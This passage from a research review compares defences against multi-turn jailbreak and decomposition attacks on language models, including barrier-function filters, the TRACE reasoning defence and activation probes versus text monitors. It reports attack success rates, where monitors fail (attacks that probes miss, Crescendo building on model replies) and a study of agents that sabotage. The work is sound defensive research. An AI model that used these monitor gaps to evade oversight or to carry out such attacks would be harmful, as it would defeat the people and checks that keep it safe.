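Here uₖ is an embedding of the k-th message, f is a small neural network, and xₖ is the state of the conversation. A second network estimates how dangerous the next message would be in that state:

h = P(unsafe) − P(most likely safe rating).

The filter blocks the message if h + η is zero or more, where a larger η makes it stricter.

Hu and colleagues computed the embeddings with small sentence encoders separate from the protected model, by default all-mpnet-base-v2. They trained the filter on conversations with GPT-3.5-turbo and applied it unchanged to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose activations outsiders can't read. The results are therefore evidence about text embeddings and don't show that the protected model represents a user's purpose.

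At the stricter setting, the filter lowered the success rate against GPT-4o from 56.5% to 26.0% for Crescendo and from 60.0% to 3.5% for ActorAttack. The same setting reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score on MMLU, a general-knowledge test, from 66.0% to 46.7%, because the filter blocked unfamiliar but harmless questions. The weaker result on Crescendo may partly be because the state depends only on the user's messages, while Crescendo builds on the model's replies. Those replies affect the filter's training but not what it blocks during a conversation.

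*BarrierSteer* (2026) also builds a barrier from a model's own activations, and uses it to steer them away from harmful regions as the model writes. Replacing its five-layer networks with linear probes more than tripled the rate of harmful responses in one test, so linear probes may miss some of the information in the activations.

*TRACE* is more explicit. Before each reply, the protected model writes down any signs of manipulation in the conversation so far, sets out an innocent and a malicious reading of the user's intent, and rates how plausible each one is. It then decides whether to answer, answer cautiously or refuse. Miah, Anika and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to do this and compared their method with other defences. STAIR, in the table, is an earlier defence in which the model also reasons in writing.

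| Defence | Crescendo succeeds | ActorAttack succeeds | X-Teaming succeeds | Average over seven attacks | Harmless prompts fully answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.2% | 45.0% | 90.8% | 74.9% | 93.0% |
| Neural barrier function | 60.0% | 7.5% | 85.8% | 50.6% | 87.5% |
| STAIR | 10.0% | 10.0% | 44.2% | 31.4% | 53.1% |
| *TRACE* | 14.2% | 4.2% | 20.8% | 14.5% | 93.3% |

The barrier did well against some methods and hardly helped against others. TRACE was more consistent, although its training data included five of the seven attack methods. With the other two methods, attacks succeeded about 20% of the time against TRACE, compared with 74.2% and 31.7% against the barrier. In attack conversations, the share of turns that TRACE flagged for a sign of manipulation rose from 4% at the first turn to 85% at the seventh, while in benign conversations it stayed near zero.

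These are good results for reasoning about a whole conversation, but they mostly concern escalation. An attack counted as successful if the model gave a harmful reply, but a decomposition attack may succeed without one. The harmless prompts in the last column were single requests, so they don't show how often TRACE would refuse during a long, innocent conversation on a sensitive subject.

The comparison also doesn't test activations against text, because both methods start from text and TRACE has the advantage of a much larger model that has learned to explain the user's intent. A fair test would train a probe on the same conversations, using the activations of TRACE's model before it writes its assessment. If the probe did as well, the written reasoning would be unnecessary. If it did much worse, the model might be working out the user's purpose only as it writes.

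### Probes and text monitors on the same cases

Neither of the two closest comparisons fully answers this question. Pramod and colleagues have suitable decomposed tasks but deliberately exclude monitors that read activations. Kramár and colleagues ran both kinds of monitor on the same multi-turn attacks, but those attacks ended in openly malicious requests. *Safeguarding agents against decomposition attacks*, a University of Oxford student project description, describes monitoring across several turns as much less studied than monitoring a model's outputs or internal states.

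*Telling FIBS* (2026) compares probes and text monitors on the same steps of an agent's work, using AUROC and the share of cases caught at a 1% false-positive rate. Researchers could adapt this design, but the misconduct it covers is sabotage by the agent itself. A sabotaging agent is pursuing the hidden purpose, so there is a direct reason to expect its activations to reflect that purpose. In a decomposition attack, the purpose is the user's, and the agent may never infer it. In the study, some commercial models used as text monitors refused to judge certain steps, which a probe can't do, or their providers blocked the request.

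The approaches also differ in what they cost, when they can raise an alarm and what they give a human reviewer.

| Approach | Extra computation | When it can raise an alarm | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | Almost none | At each user message, before the reply | A score |
| Text monitor on the whole conversation | Rereads the text at every check | At any message it checks | Written reasons, sometimes with quotes |
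| Stateful online monitor | One judgement per request, with occasional joint reviews | At any request, with more evidence once related sessions accumulate | The related sessions |
| Neural barrier function | A small encoder and two small networks | At each user message, before the reply | A score |
| *TRACE* | About 250 extra tokens per benign turn and 520 per attack turn | Before each reply | Signs of manipulation and two readings of the user's intent |

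When a monitor gives written reasons for an alarm, a reviewer can check the alarm more easily, which matters when most alarms are false. If the reasons quote the conversation, the reviewer can confirm that the evidence exists, though the reasons do not prove how the monitor reached its verdict. A probe gives only a score, so the reviewer has to look for the evidence in the conversation.

### Probes as a first stage

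The strongest argument for using activations at present is that a probe could select which conversations a text monitor reads, using little compute. The probe in Anthropic's final system already does this.

Suppose a probe catches 80% of attacks and flags 5% of harmless conversations. A text monitor then reads only the flagged conversations, about one in 20, and catches 95% of the attacks among them while wrongly flagging 10% of the harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the system catches 0.80 × 0.95 = 76% of attacks and flags 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5% of harmless conversations. With 100 attacks in a million conversations, the system raises about 66 false alarms for each attack caught, compared with more than 1,000 for the text monitor alone.

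The errors are unlikely to be independent, because a harmless conversation on a sensitive subject could trigger false alarms in both detectors. In the worst case, the text monitor would also flag every conversation that the probe wrongly flags, and the false-alarm rate would stay at 5%.

A more serious problem is that the text monitor never receives an attack that the probe misses. Decomposed tasks are the most likely to be missed, since the model may answer each piece without any internal sign of concern. In Karne's tests on single prompts, the better probe, at its strict threshold, caught only 22% of the indirect harmful requests that the model answered. With that probe and threshold as the first stage, a text monitor could catch at most 22% of them.

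An operator could lower the probe's threshold so that it flags more conversations, which is reasonable if a flag only triggers a second check. The text monitor could also read every conversation at fixed intervals, and sooner if the probe's score is high. Attacks that the probe missed would then still reach the text monitor, though several messages later. The scheduled checks would also let the operator estimate how many attacks the probe misses, at least among those the text monitor can detect.
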